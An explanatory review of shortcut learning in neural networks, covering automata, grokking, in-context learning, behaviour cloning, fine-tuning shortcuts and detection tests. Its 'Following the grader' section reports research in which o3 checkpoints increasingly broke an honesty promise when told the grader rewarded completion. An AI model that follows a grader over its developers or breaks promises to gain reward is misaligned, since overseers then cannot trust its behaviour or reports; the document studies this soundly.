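An automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state after each. A simple example is a light with two symbols, "toggle" and "do nothing". Finding the light's state after 100 symbols by following each update in order takes 100 steps. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer can do it with far fewer than 100 layers. Each symbol acts as a function from the old state to the new one. The network can combine neighbouring functions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 100 symbols take about seven rounds.

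A transformer can simulate many automata with a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. To determine whether the light is on, attention can count the toggles in one layer, and the feedforward network then checks whether the count is odd. Other automata, such as one that tracks the order of five shuffled objects, require more layers for longer sequences unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

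Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using fresh sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences. Training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell with further steps.

These shallow solutions are called shortcuts because they skip the step-by-step computation. In theory, they are correct on every sequence of a given length, but the trained networks made errors. A network that counts toggles must learn which counts are odd from the counts that appear in its training data. If each symbol is equally likely to be a toggle or not, only about one 100-symbol sequence in 1,000 has more than 65 toggles. If 80% of the symbols are toggles at test time, almost every sequence does. Accuracy fell as the share of toggles moved away from 50%, and fell sharply on sequences longer than those used in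 training. More data from the same source would help only slowly, because high counts would still be rare.

More computation per input solved the problem. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write down each state before working out the next, with attention biased towards recent tokens. These transformers kept perfect accuracy when the share of toggles or the length of the sequence changed, and so did a recurrent network. Both take one sequential step per symbol, so they are slower than the shallow solution.

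### Paths too long for the network

When training examples need more depth than a network has, they can push it towards a heuristic, even on inputs it could solve correctly. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, using graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges between some of them. The network receives a table of the edges and must decide whether a path connects each pair of nodes.

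Two-layer transformers were trained on random graphs with 20 nodes, in which each possible edge had an 8% chance of being present. They nearly always got every pair of nodes right on new random graphs. But they made at least one error on almost every graph made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques, in which every pair of nodes has an edge.

To explain this, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer. Suppose that each node has a record of all nodes within distance d. Attention can match two nodes whose records overlap, and these can be up to 2d apart. If one node then copies the other's record, its own record reaches up to 3d. The records start with direct neighbours, so after L layers

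greatest distance = 3ᴸ

Ye and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, a two-layer transformer can solve every graph in which connected nodes are at most 9 steps apart, and a three-layer transformer can do so up to 27 steps. They also prove that if the weights are nonnegative, the network fails on some graph where the greatest distance is one step longer. Their trained networks had no such restriction on the weights, but they too were reliable only up to these distances.

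Nodes in a chain of ten are at most nine steps apart, so the two-layer networks had enough depth for the chains. The analysis shows that the weights can split into two parts. One part passes information only along edges and carries out the algorithm. The other uses only each node's number of edges and predicts that two nodes with many edges are connected. This prediction is usually right in a random graph, where nodes with many edges tend to belong to the same large cluster, but it is wrong for every pair of nodes in different cliques.

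Both parts grow early in training, and the data then determine which one prevails. Let p be the probability the network gives to a path between two nodes. With the loss used in the theory, and leaving out a constant factor, each pair changes its own score with a force of

- 1/p − 1 upwards if a path exists
- 1 downwards if no path exists

Once the algorithm has raised p to 0.99 for a connected pair, the upward force is only 0.01. But a two-layer network cannot use the algorithm on a pair 12 steps apart, so only the heuristic can raise p there. If p is 0.1, the upward force is 9, which equals the downward force from nine unconnected pairs. A fairly small number of distant pairs can therefore sustain the heuristic, which the unconnected pairs could otherwise drive to zero.

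As a remedy, Ye and colleagues leave graphs with distances beyond the network's limit out of the training data. In a one-layer version of the simplified model, the algorithm then accounted for nearly all of the weights. Standard two-layer transformers trained on the remaining 20-node graphs generalised to the two chains and did better on the cliques. Keeping a small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm. Leaving out too many graphs made one-layer networks generalise worse. These networks can handle distance 3, but they failed on longer chains if no training graph had a distance above 2.

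Ye and colleagues report that deeper networks trained on unrestricted graphs also failed on the two chains, even though three layers can handle any path in a 20-node graph. Examples beyond the limit are therefore not the only cause of the heuristic. A deeper network may also need training graphs with distances close to its own, higher limit.

### Copying by position or by content

A network can also settle on a heuristic when it is deep enough to handle every example. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses sequences of random tokens in which a special trigger token appears twice, followed by the same token each time. The network must predict that token at the trigger's second occurrence.

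Each training sequence contains ℓ irrelevant tokens, a trigger and its answer, another ℓ irrelevant tokens, and then the same trigger again. If ℓ is 3, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5, so the network can find the answer from position alone. It could instead use an induction head, an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Only the induction head still works when the two stretches of irrelevant tokens differ in length.

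The positional shortcut has an agreement rate of 100% in training, so more sequences of the same kind would not expose it. A wider variety of lengths can weaken it, however. Only sequences with ℓ = 3 strengthen the link from position 9 to position 5, while sequences of every length strengthen the induction head. At the start, attention is spread evenly over the sequence, so longer sequences give a weaker signal to both. If qₗ is the share of training sequences with length ℓ, the strength of the strongest positional link relative to the induction head is roughly

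R = largest value of qₗ/ℓ ÷ sum of all values of qₗ/ℓ

Kawata and colleagues prove that the network generalises to every other layout if R is below a certain threshold, and fails on some layouts if R is above a second threshold. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of different trigger tokens. With more triggers, each gets a smaller share of the induction signal, but the positional signal stays the same.

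The table gives R for several mixes of lengths. It also gives the average of ℓ², because the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length.

| Lengths in the training data | R | Average ℓ² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 1.00 | 9 |
| 1 to 6, equally common | 0.41 | 15 |
| 3 to 8, equally common | 0.27 | 33 |
| 10 to 15, equally common | 0.20 | 159 |
| 1 to 6, in proportion to length | 0.17 | 21 |

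The last mix has the lowest R and takes about an eighth as much compute as the mix of lengths from 10 to 15. Kawata and colleagues prove that mixes of this shape reach a given R with the least compute per sequence. Giving every length an equal share can be very inefficient. To bring R down to 0.1, an equal mix starting at length 1 needs more than 12,000 different lengths, but one starting at length 10 needs only 17.

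The theorem holds even with unlimited data, so more data alone does not remove the shortcut. It covers a one-layer network that receives each token together with the previous one. Training consists of only one large step for each of two weight matrices, so the theorem doesn't show whether longer training would change the result. In experiments with the same network, a wider range of lengths improved accuracy on rearranged sequences, and the range had to be wider when there were more triggers. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same trend, but less sharply.

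### Grokking

A network can also memorise its training examples before it learns a general algorithm. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. One table was for division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. A transformer trained on half of this table reached nearly perfect training accuracy within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely rose before 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect only after about a million.

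Power and colleagues named this delay grokking, and Edelman and colleagues later saw it on parity tasks. A model stopped at 10,000 steps, when training accuracy was already perfect, would have been little more than a lookup table. An ordinary held-out test would detect this, but it could not show whether more training would help.

Networks needed more steps when they had less data. For a table of ways to reorder five objects, when the training data covered 25% to 30% of the entries, each percentage point removed raised the median training time by 40% to 50%. At that rate, training takes five to eight times as long with 25% of the table as with 30%. Networks trained on some other operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, did not generalise within 100,000 steps even with 95% of the table.

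Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network learns during this delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, a task similar to the addition task that Huang and colleagues inserted into OLMo's training text. The transformer was trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers and generalised after about 10,000 passes.

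The network treats each number a as an angle, 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k. It adds the angles for a and b using trigonometric identities, then gives each possible answer c the score

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

All the cosines equal 1 at the correct answer. With a single k, the best wrong answer would still score 0.998, but with several values of k, the cosines partly cancel at the wrong answers. The main network used five values of k. When Nanda and colleagues removed the corresponding five frequencies, performance fell to chance. When they removed all the others instead, performance improved slightly.

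They could then track the algorithm during training. It grew steadily while test accuracy was low, much like the hidden progress on parities. Test accuracy jumped later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still explains grokking this way.

### When no number of steps is enough

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why a network stops using a lookup table that already fits the training data. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one procedure. Cross-entropy loss is lower when correct answers are more confident, and weight decay penalises large weights, so training favours circuits that produce confident correct answers from small weights. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, whereas a general rule covers new examples without them. This resembles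 the two-part code, with the size of the weights in place of bits.

The two circuits are therefore equally efficient at a critical dataset size. On larger datasets, a network that starts by memorising can still lower its total loss by switching to the rule, though the rule takes longer to learn. On smaller datasets, memorising gives the lower total loss, so more training steps do not help the network learn the rule.

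Varma and colleagues took networks that had already learned the general rule for modular addition and trained them further on a small part of the data. Below a sharp threshold in dataset size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, an effect they call ungrokking. As they had predicted, the strength of weight decay did not affect the final accuracy.

Near the threshold, a network can end up with a mixture of both circuits. Of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six ended with partial generalisation, including one with 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of passes before generalising fully.

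The explanation relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues' million-step run used none. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar, weaker preference for efficient circuits. Other conditions also affect grokking. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. Varma and colleagues attribute the delay on the non-arithmetic tasks to very large starting weights. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) induced grokking by adding inputs with spurious information, and also found it in linear regression. It is unclear how often a sharp switch occurs in realistic tasks, where a network has many circuits that differ in efficiency and learning speed.

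### Phases of in-context learning

In-context learning is a network's ability to adapt to the examples in its input without changing its weights. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studies it with Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A two-layer transformer was trained to predict the next state in sequences that each came from one of K chains with ten states.

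As in Wurgaft and colleagues' urn task, the network can generalise by estimating the chain's behaviour from the sequence, or memorise by recognising the training chain and using stored probabilities. Each method has a simple version, which uses only how often each state occurs, and a full version, which uses pairs of consecutive states, so there are four phases. The full generalising method is a form of induction head that averages over the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state.

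All the networks began with the simple general method. What they learned next depended on the number of chains:

| Training chains | What the network learned next |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | It memorised the chains and never learned the full general method |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It learned the full general method, then replaced it by memorising |
| More than about 7,000 | It learned the full general method and kept it |

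In the middle range, more training steps eventually make the network worse on new chains, because memorising gives a lower loss on the training chains. The delay before memorising grows as K approaches the upper threshold, roughly quadrupling each time the remaining distance halves. The figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from this trend, and a second estimate gave about 5,000.

The lower threshold depends on which method the network learns faster. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head, without changing the data or the architecture, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose tenfold. Both results support Nguyen and Reddy's explanation of similar switches. With K at the threshold, some networks formed an induction head early, while others trained on the same chains had not formed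 one after 50,000 steps.

The upper threshold seems to depend on how many chains the network can store. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that retrieves the probabilities lowered the threshold by a factor of ten. A larger network may therefore need more varied data to keep the general method.

Weight decay can also affect whether a general method lasts. Varma and colleagues cite a finding by Singh and others that in-context learning from induction heads remained strong with weight decay but was later replaced by memorised answers without it. They suggest that the general method is the more efficient circuit when the dataset is large enough. However, many of Chou and Hoang's networks returned to the shortcut even with stronger weight decay.

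### Rules with a missing entry

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tested whether a transformer can learn a rule when the training data never directly show part of it. In one experiment, the input is a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray left one of them out of the training loss wherever it occurred.

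This rule is a parity, so changing any one cell reverses the result. Gray proves that nearest-neighbour and several other similarity-based methods must fail on the missing pattern. The training data still contain indirect evidence about it, because a wrong value for that pattern causes errors at later time steps that count in the loss. The missing value can be determined from two time steps but not from one, so a network trained to predict only one step ahead could not work it out from its data, however long it trained.

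Gray trained two-layer transformers to predict four steps ahead. After 50 passes over the data, 8 of 80 runs had recovered the missing value. With 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded on the patterns that had failed at first, so many of the earlier runs had had too few training steps. Accuracy on the missing pattern stayed near zero until accuracy on the visible patterns passed about 85%, then rose sharply.

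In a second experiment, the network had to work out which two operations turned three given numbers into a fourth, then apply the second operation to a new number. There were seven operations, such as AND and XOR, and Gray left one of the 49 ordered pairs out of training in each run. On the four left-out pairs that Gray analysed in detail, average accuracy was 28% to 73% when the network wrote out its intermediate results and 6% to 33% when it didn't.

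## Shortcuts in large pretrained models

Most large models learn in at least two stages. Pretraining fits the model to a large, general collection of text or images, and fine-tuning adapts it to a particular task with much less data. Extra compute in either stage might reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut, since pretraining may teach it the core feature before fine-tuning begins, and longer fine-tuning may teach it to use that feature. Reliance also depends on data coverage, meaning how often the shortcut is wrong or missing in the training data. Larger projects usually have more pretraining compute, more fine-tuning compute and broader data coverage, so comparing a small model with a large one seldom shows which of these mattered.

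### Copying the last action in video games

Some of the best evidence that scale helps comes from behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to act by predicting what a person did next. Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings that show whether the brake light is on. A driver who is braking usually keeps braking, so the light predicts the next action well. The network may then learn to brake because the light is on, whether or not anything is in the way, an error researchers call causal confusion.

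Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, built a small version of this task. The input contains an obstacle signal, the brake light from the previous step and three random numbers. The right action is to brake exactly when there is an obstacle. If obstacles come and go every ten steps, the light has an agreement rate of 90%, because it is wrong only on the step when an obstacle appears or disappears. They scored each network by

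causality = log P(brake | obstacle, light off) − log P(brake | no obstacle, light on)

With natural logarithms, a network that gives these two cases probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 2.2. A network that follows the light gives them the reverse probabilities and scores −2.2. Every network with ReLU hidden layers learned approximately the right rule, and deeper ones learned it in fewer steps.

A linear network made no progress, although it could have solved the task with a weight on the obstacle signal. This is odd, because Nagarajan and colleagues' linear classifiers did shift slowly towards the core feature. The learning rate or the length of training may explain the difference.

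Yue and colleagues then trained much larger networks from scratch on recordings of people playing more than 40 video games. Twenty times a second, each network receives the screen image and the player's past actions and predicts the next key presses and mouse movements. If a player holds each key for a second, the action changes on about one frame in 20, so a network that copied the last action would be right about 95% of the time.

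The researchers trained four sizes of network, from 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on 6% to 100% of a set of 500 million frames. Each run made repeated passes over its data until the network overfitted or stopped improving, so the networks had enough training steps. To measure how much the networks relied on the images, the researchers replaced some frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the past actions unchanged, and recorded how much the predictions changed. If a network only copied the last action, its predictions would not change. The change generally grew with both model size and the amount of data, except on the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames.

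The smaller datasets came from the same collection, so copying probably had a similar agreement rate in all of them. The number of exceptions grew with dataset size, which is how more data favours the core feature in Marty and colleagues' account.

However, the measure kept rising with further passes over the data even after the networks had begun to overfit. A network that has memorised its training frames, or that is more confident, may also react strongly to a changed image. The score therefore shows that larger networks depend more on what is on the screen, but not that they respond to the right things on it.

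Depth and size are also hard to separate, as the four designs and their scores in two simple test games show:

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Racing lap, seconds | Shooting, hits made minus hits taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 10 | 1,024 | 42 | 24 |
| 300 million | 20 | 1,024 | 37 | 21 |
| 600 million | 9 | 2,048 | 44 | 28 |
| 1.2 billion | 22 | 2,048 | 37 | 37 |

The two deeper networks were faster in the racing game, while the two wider ones did better in the shooting game. Each score averages only three runs, so these patterns could be due to chance. In commercial games, human judges who did not know which model was playing preferred the largest one.

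Hiding past actions from the networks would have removed this shortcut at any scale. Yue and colleagues kept them because seeing them led the networks to hold keys down for several frames at a time and play more like people.

### Features that pretraining supplies

If pretraining supplies part of a core feature's description, as Marty and colleagues suggest, a network should need less task data to switch to that feature. By their formula, if the part still missing is a tenth as long, the network needs a tenth as many examples, for instance 660 instead of 6,600. This would fit Pham and colleagues' finding that making networks larger helped only if they were pretrained.

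*Cortex* (2026) illustrates how little compute a task can take to learn when the visual features already exist. Its Quake-playing network has 11 million trainable parameters and takes its visual features from DINOv3, a pretrained image network whose weights stay fixed. It was trained on 475 hours of Quake from Yue and colleagues' collection. Once the features have been computed, a training pass takes 3.3 minutes on one consumer graphics card. However, a network built on pretrained features can still learn to rely on the wrong ones.

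More pretraining does not always improve behaviour. Yue and colleagues pretrained a 600-million-parameter network on about ten times as much gameplay video as they had in their original recordings, then fine-tuned it on those recordings. Another network had predicted the actions in the extra video. The pretrained network's test loss was substantially lower than without pretraining, but the judges did not significantly prefer its play. Yue and colleagues suspect that it learned movements from other games in the extra video.

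### Cameras and compression

Models can also learn shortcuts during pretraining. Photographers tend to use different cameras and settings for different subjects, such as longer focal lengths for football than for plots of land. Cameras and image software leave traces in the pixels that people rarely notice. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examined whether these traces affect vision encoders, the networks that turn images into features for other tasks.

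In one test, they classified each image by finding the labelled images that the encoder represented most similarly. First they gave the labelled images of the correct class the same JPEG compression as the test image and gave all the others a different compression. Then they swapped the two compressions. An encoder unaffected by compression would be equally accurate both times, so the difference in accuracy measures how much compression affects the encoder.

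Encoders pretrained on ImageNet-21k were more easily distracted than encoders of the same design pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-1k. However, ImageNet-21k also has a stronger link between compression and class (0.067 compared with 0.047, on a scale from 0 to 1), so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of a stronger cue.

To separate them, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet-1k. They assigned each of its 1,000 classes one of 22 compression settings, and varied the share of images that used their class's setting rather than a random one. They used the same images and the same network, a ResNet-50, throughout. As the link between class and compression grew stronger, compression interfered more with the encoder. Strong links also noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary test images, but weak ones did not.

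Even a perfect link between compression setting and class leaves about 45 possible classes for each setting, so it supplies only 4.5 of the 10 bits needed to identify a class. Training with a perfect link still seriously damaged the encoder. In a plot of two classes, the images separated by compression setting, and the classes were almost completely mixed.

The researchers also trained networks to match photographs with captions, using three sets of 6.4 million photographs each. Networks trained on the set with the strongest link between camera settings and topics were the most easily distracted by camera type and the worst at recognising what the photographs showed. The sets were equal in size, so the amount of data cannot explain this. However, the selection may also have changed the variety of subjects, since the strongly linked set used only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination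 of camera settings.

Adding AI-generated images to the training data may not remove the compression cue. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same compression settings. These networks relied on compression about as much as networks trained on real photographs, presumably because the generator had reproduced compression traces from its own training images.

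Encoders in the DINO family, which learn without labels or captions, were less sensitive. This may be because they have no labels that could be predicted from the camera. Another possible reason is that DINOv2's training blurs images and changes their colours, which also reduced sensitivity in an ordinary ResNet-50.

### Dates inserted into fine-tuning data

In the Brown University thesis *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) studied a shortcut that appears only during fine-tuning. He inserted dates into texts of one class, such as positive film reviews, and fine-tuned language models on the resulting data. In other experiments, he used country names or web-page code instead.

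The models learned through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to them. The rank determines how many trainable numbers the correction has. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, a rank-1 correction has 8,192, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix.

A single inserted token was enough to determine nearly all of a model's answers. The model was fine-tuned on data where a date always accompanied class 0. Given 25,000 test reviews with a date in each, it assigned 24,686 to class 0. When the date had accompanied class 1 in training, the model assigned 24,488 to class 1. Without inserted dates in the training data, the split was 14,003 to 10,997. The date had an agreement rate of 100%, so the model could fit the training labels without using the text of the reviews.

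To test the effects of model size and longer training, Mateos Salles inserted more text, but only in half the examples of one class. The inserted text consisted of dates and amounted to a tenth of each example's length. He compared accuracy on test sets with and without dates. The table gives the difference in percentage points for film reviews and for common-sense questions with five possible answers.

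| Model | Parameters | Reviews, rank 1 | Reviews, rank 64 | Questions, rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Arctic XS | 22 million | 20.14 | 6.97 | 9.96 |
| OpenELM | 270 million | 18.51 | 1.70 | 9.23 |
| Snowflake Arctic L | 335 million | 11.61 | 4.02 | 8.99 |
| OpenELM | 3 billion | 8.64 | 1.19 | 8.76 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.95 | 0.85 | 2.98 |

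Larger models appear to depend much less on the dates. The two 3-billion-parameter models have very different gaps on two of the three measures, so pretraining or design must matter as well as size.

But a small gap does not prove that a model ignores the dates. If the test set follows the same pattern as the training set, then

gap = (share of the class with dates ÷ number of classes) × (accuracy on that class with dates − accuracy without)

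The gap can be at most 25 points for the reviews and 10 for the questions. Llama 3's gap of 0.85 points means dates raised its accuracy on the affected reviews by 3.4 points. If Llama 3 already got 96% of those reviews right without a date, it could gain at most 4 points, so it may have followed the date nearly every time. Putting dates in reviews of the opposite class, as in the single-token experiment, would show whether it did.

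Longer training reduced the gap but did not close it. For the 22-million-parameter model at rank 1, the gap fell from 20.14 points after 500 steps to 6.95 after 5,000 and 5.27 after 30,000. Most of the gap at 500 steps therefore came from too little training. At rank 64, the gap fell from 6.97 points to 4.26, then stayed about the same.

Some reliance on dates should remain because no training review has a date that points to the wrong class. The model has to learn about sentiment to classify the reviews without dates, and more steps can improve its reading of them, but training never penalizes it for using dates. The same is true of a larger model. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had a gap of 12.26 points after 7,500 steps, far larger than Llama 3's. The two models come from different families, so this doesn't show that size caused the larger gap.

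A higher rank narrowed the gap on the reviews, but it widened the gap for the 22-million-parameter model when Mateos Salles inserted only one token in each affected review. His explanation is that a rank-1 correction is enough to detect a date, while learning about sentiment takes several directions, so the extra rank helps only when the date leaves much of the loss unexplained. However, when the single token was a date, the gap for the 335-million-parameter model narrowed slightly as rank increased.

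Coverage mattered even more for images. Mateos Salles fine-tuned the vision encoder of CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, on CIFAR-10 photographs, with a different patch for each of the ten classes. The gap was at most 4.0 points when 75% of the images had patches, but 77 to 89 points, depending on the rank, when all of them did. Leaving a quarter of the images plain kept the encoder able to recognise objects, though it may still have relied on the patch when there was one.

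Fine-tuning all of CLIP to match images with class captions left almost no gap. Mateos Salles credits the caption-matching loss, but Stojnić and colleagues trained networks from scratch with the same kind of loss, and those networks learned camera cues. The protection may therefore come from pretraining. CLIP could already match many of these photographs to their captions, so relying on a patch could reduce the loss only slightly.

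He also tested whether Phi-3.5-vision, a model that answers questions about images, would pick up the patches from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. It did not, and patches on the test images tended to make it less accurate.

### Following the grader

Many language models also go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Here the shortcut is to do whatever the grader rewards instead of what the user or developer wants. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full reward on every training task, even where the grader is wrong, so further training with the same grader does not remove the shortcut.

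Following the grader's preferences and following the developer's usually lead to the same behaviour, so they are hard to tell apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one behaviour and the developer prefers the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Any difference between the copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows.

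One study examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised to be honest but can complete a coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke promise, grader said to reward honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
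| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on style, such as which quotation marks to use. Their choices between users and developers changed comparatively little, so the later versions were not simply more responsive to the documents in general. Other measures changed less. On tests aimed at reward-seeking, both versions mentioned the grader in their reasoning 30% to 32% of the time.

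The trend may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

One reason models might differ is how common the behaviour is when reinforcement learning begins. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) models the change in a behaviour from one batch to the next as

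change = constant × π × Ā

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour and Ā is how far those attempts score above the average. If they earn g more reward than the other attempts, then Ā = g(1 − π), and the change is proportional to gπ(1 − π). With the same g, a behaviour found in half of all attempts gets about 25 times the push of one found in 1%. A rare habit of following the grader would therefore spread slowly at first and then faster, so a short run might barely reveal it. The report's authors found that combining prevalence with advantage predicted changes in behaviour better than prevalence alone. A related equation for reward predicted the gains in 318 training runs with a correlation of 0.79.

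Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied tasks make reward-seeking more likely, and that enough variety can make it dominant even if it starts out very rare. By contrast, variety made the shortcut less likely in Kawata and colleagues' copying task, where the positional rule worked for only one sequence length and the intended method worked for all lengths. In reinforcement learning, following the grader works on every task, so variety can favour the shortcut.

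## How shortcuts are detected

A test can miss a shortcut when the shortcut and the core feature give the same answer on most of the test examples, as with Llama 3 and the inserted dates. Better tests separate the two, but they require more knowledge of the data, the shortcut or the network's internals.

### Tests of a model's answers

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires only test examples sorted into groups. A low score shows that the model fails on a group, but the cause may be that the group is harder or contains wrong labels. It is more informative to compare examples where the suspected shortcut gives the right label with examples where it gives the wrong one. The numbers in this table are invented, for a task with two equally common answers.

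| How the model answers | Accuracy where the shortcut is right | Accuracy where the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the core feature | 95% | 95% |
| Uses the shortcut | 98% | 2% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Uses each feature half the time | 96.5% | 48.5% |

A model that has learned nothing still gets about half the answers right by luck, so a score near 50% usually indicates guessing. A score of 2% indicates a shortcut, because a model can be wrong that consistently only if it relies on information that points to the wrong answer. Both columns are necessary because the 48.5% in the last row would look like guessing without the 96.5% beside it.

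McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to detect shortcuts in models trained on MNLI. One shortcut is to answer that the second sentence follows from the first whenever the second uses only words from the first. In the MNLI training data, 2,158 examples support this rule and 261 contradict it, so it is right on 89% of the examples it applies to. Four models, including BERT, were almost always right on the HANS examples where the shortcuts gave the correct answer. On the examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, the models mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would score 50%.

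Every HANS example that contradicts the shortcut has the same correct answer, "does not follow". A model that answered "follows" to any unusual pair of sentences would therefore get similar scores without using the shortcut. BERT's errors were less uniform than such a model's would be, since it scored 39% on one type of contradicting example but 0% on sentences with the subject and object swapped.

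Shah and colleagues shuffled features in digits and photographs. In a two-class task, a shuffled feature matches the correct label half the time, so accuracy after shuffling is the average of the table's two columns. That average is 50% for a model that uses only the shortcut, so a fall to 50% signals complete reliance, provided the model did well before. Shah and colleagues also checked the network's confidence, which can fall without changing any answers.

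Deleting the feature is a less reliable way to detect a shortcut. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network may treat a blank space as the digit 1, because images of 1s have fewer white pixels than images of 0s.

The most direct test is to change only the cue and see whether the network's answer changes. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added a cue to images that lacked it and counted how often the network's answer switched to the class that the cue had accompanied in training. They classed a network as reliant on the cue if more than 85% of answers switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue tested. This test is easy to run when the cue is a hospital tag on an X-ray, but harder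 when it is the patient's apparent sex, which is difficult to change without changing anything else.

### Tests of a network's internals

A network that answers from the shortcut may have failed to learn the core feature, or may have learned it and given it little weight. To find out which, researchers can keep the other layers fixed and retrain only the last one on data where the shortcut is uninformative. If the new layer predicts the label well, the earlier layers already supplied the core feature. (The same procedure is also a remedy.)

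Kirichenko and colleagues applied this test to images with a digit above an item of clothing. When the digit always matched the label in training, the network had 0% accuracy on its worst group, yet a retrained last layer could identify the clothing with high accuracy. For digits above photographs, a retrained last layer came close to the best possible accuracy when the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, but not when it always matched.

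A network trained on a version of Waterbirds in which every background matched the bird's habitat had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% when the birds appeared on plain grey. The network was pretrained, so most of its ability to recognize birds may have come from that earlier training.

A network that already represents the core feature but does not use it needs no more compute to find it, though more training steps might still change how much weight the feature gets. Retraining the last layer does not always work, and it helped only slightly in Qiu and colleagues' staircase experiment with a fixed dataset. One reason, according to *Freeze then Train* (2022), is that ordinary training learns the core feature well only if that feature predicts the label with much less noise than the spurious feature does.

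Attribution maps colour each pixel by its estimated influence on the answer, so researchers can use them to look for shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues tested the maps on networks trained with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as the cue. The maps usually highlighted the tag when a network relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it for normal networks, and they did not reliably reveal the blur.

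The researchers then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how readily they would recommend a network for use. Without a warning about possible cues, no type of explanation led people to clearly reject the networks that relied on them. With a warning, only people who saw scores for named concepts rejected these networks, with a median rating of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable to some explanation methods.

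*Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a way to check an attribution method before relying on it. The study added a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images, in steps of ten percentage points, and trained a network at each rate. A sound method should attribute less to the real content of the images as the network's accuracy on images without the block falls.

Some cues are invisible to people. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally cannot. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a statistical comparison. It ranks image regions by their influence across a whole test set, for both the network under test and a network trained to predict sex, and measures how similar the two rankings are. A third network, trained on balanced data,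 provides a baseline for how similar they would be without the shortcut. The method gives only correlational evidence, and someone must choose the attribute to test in advance.

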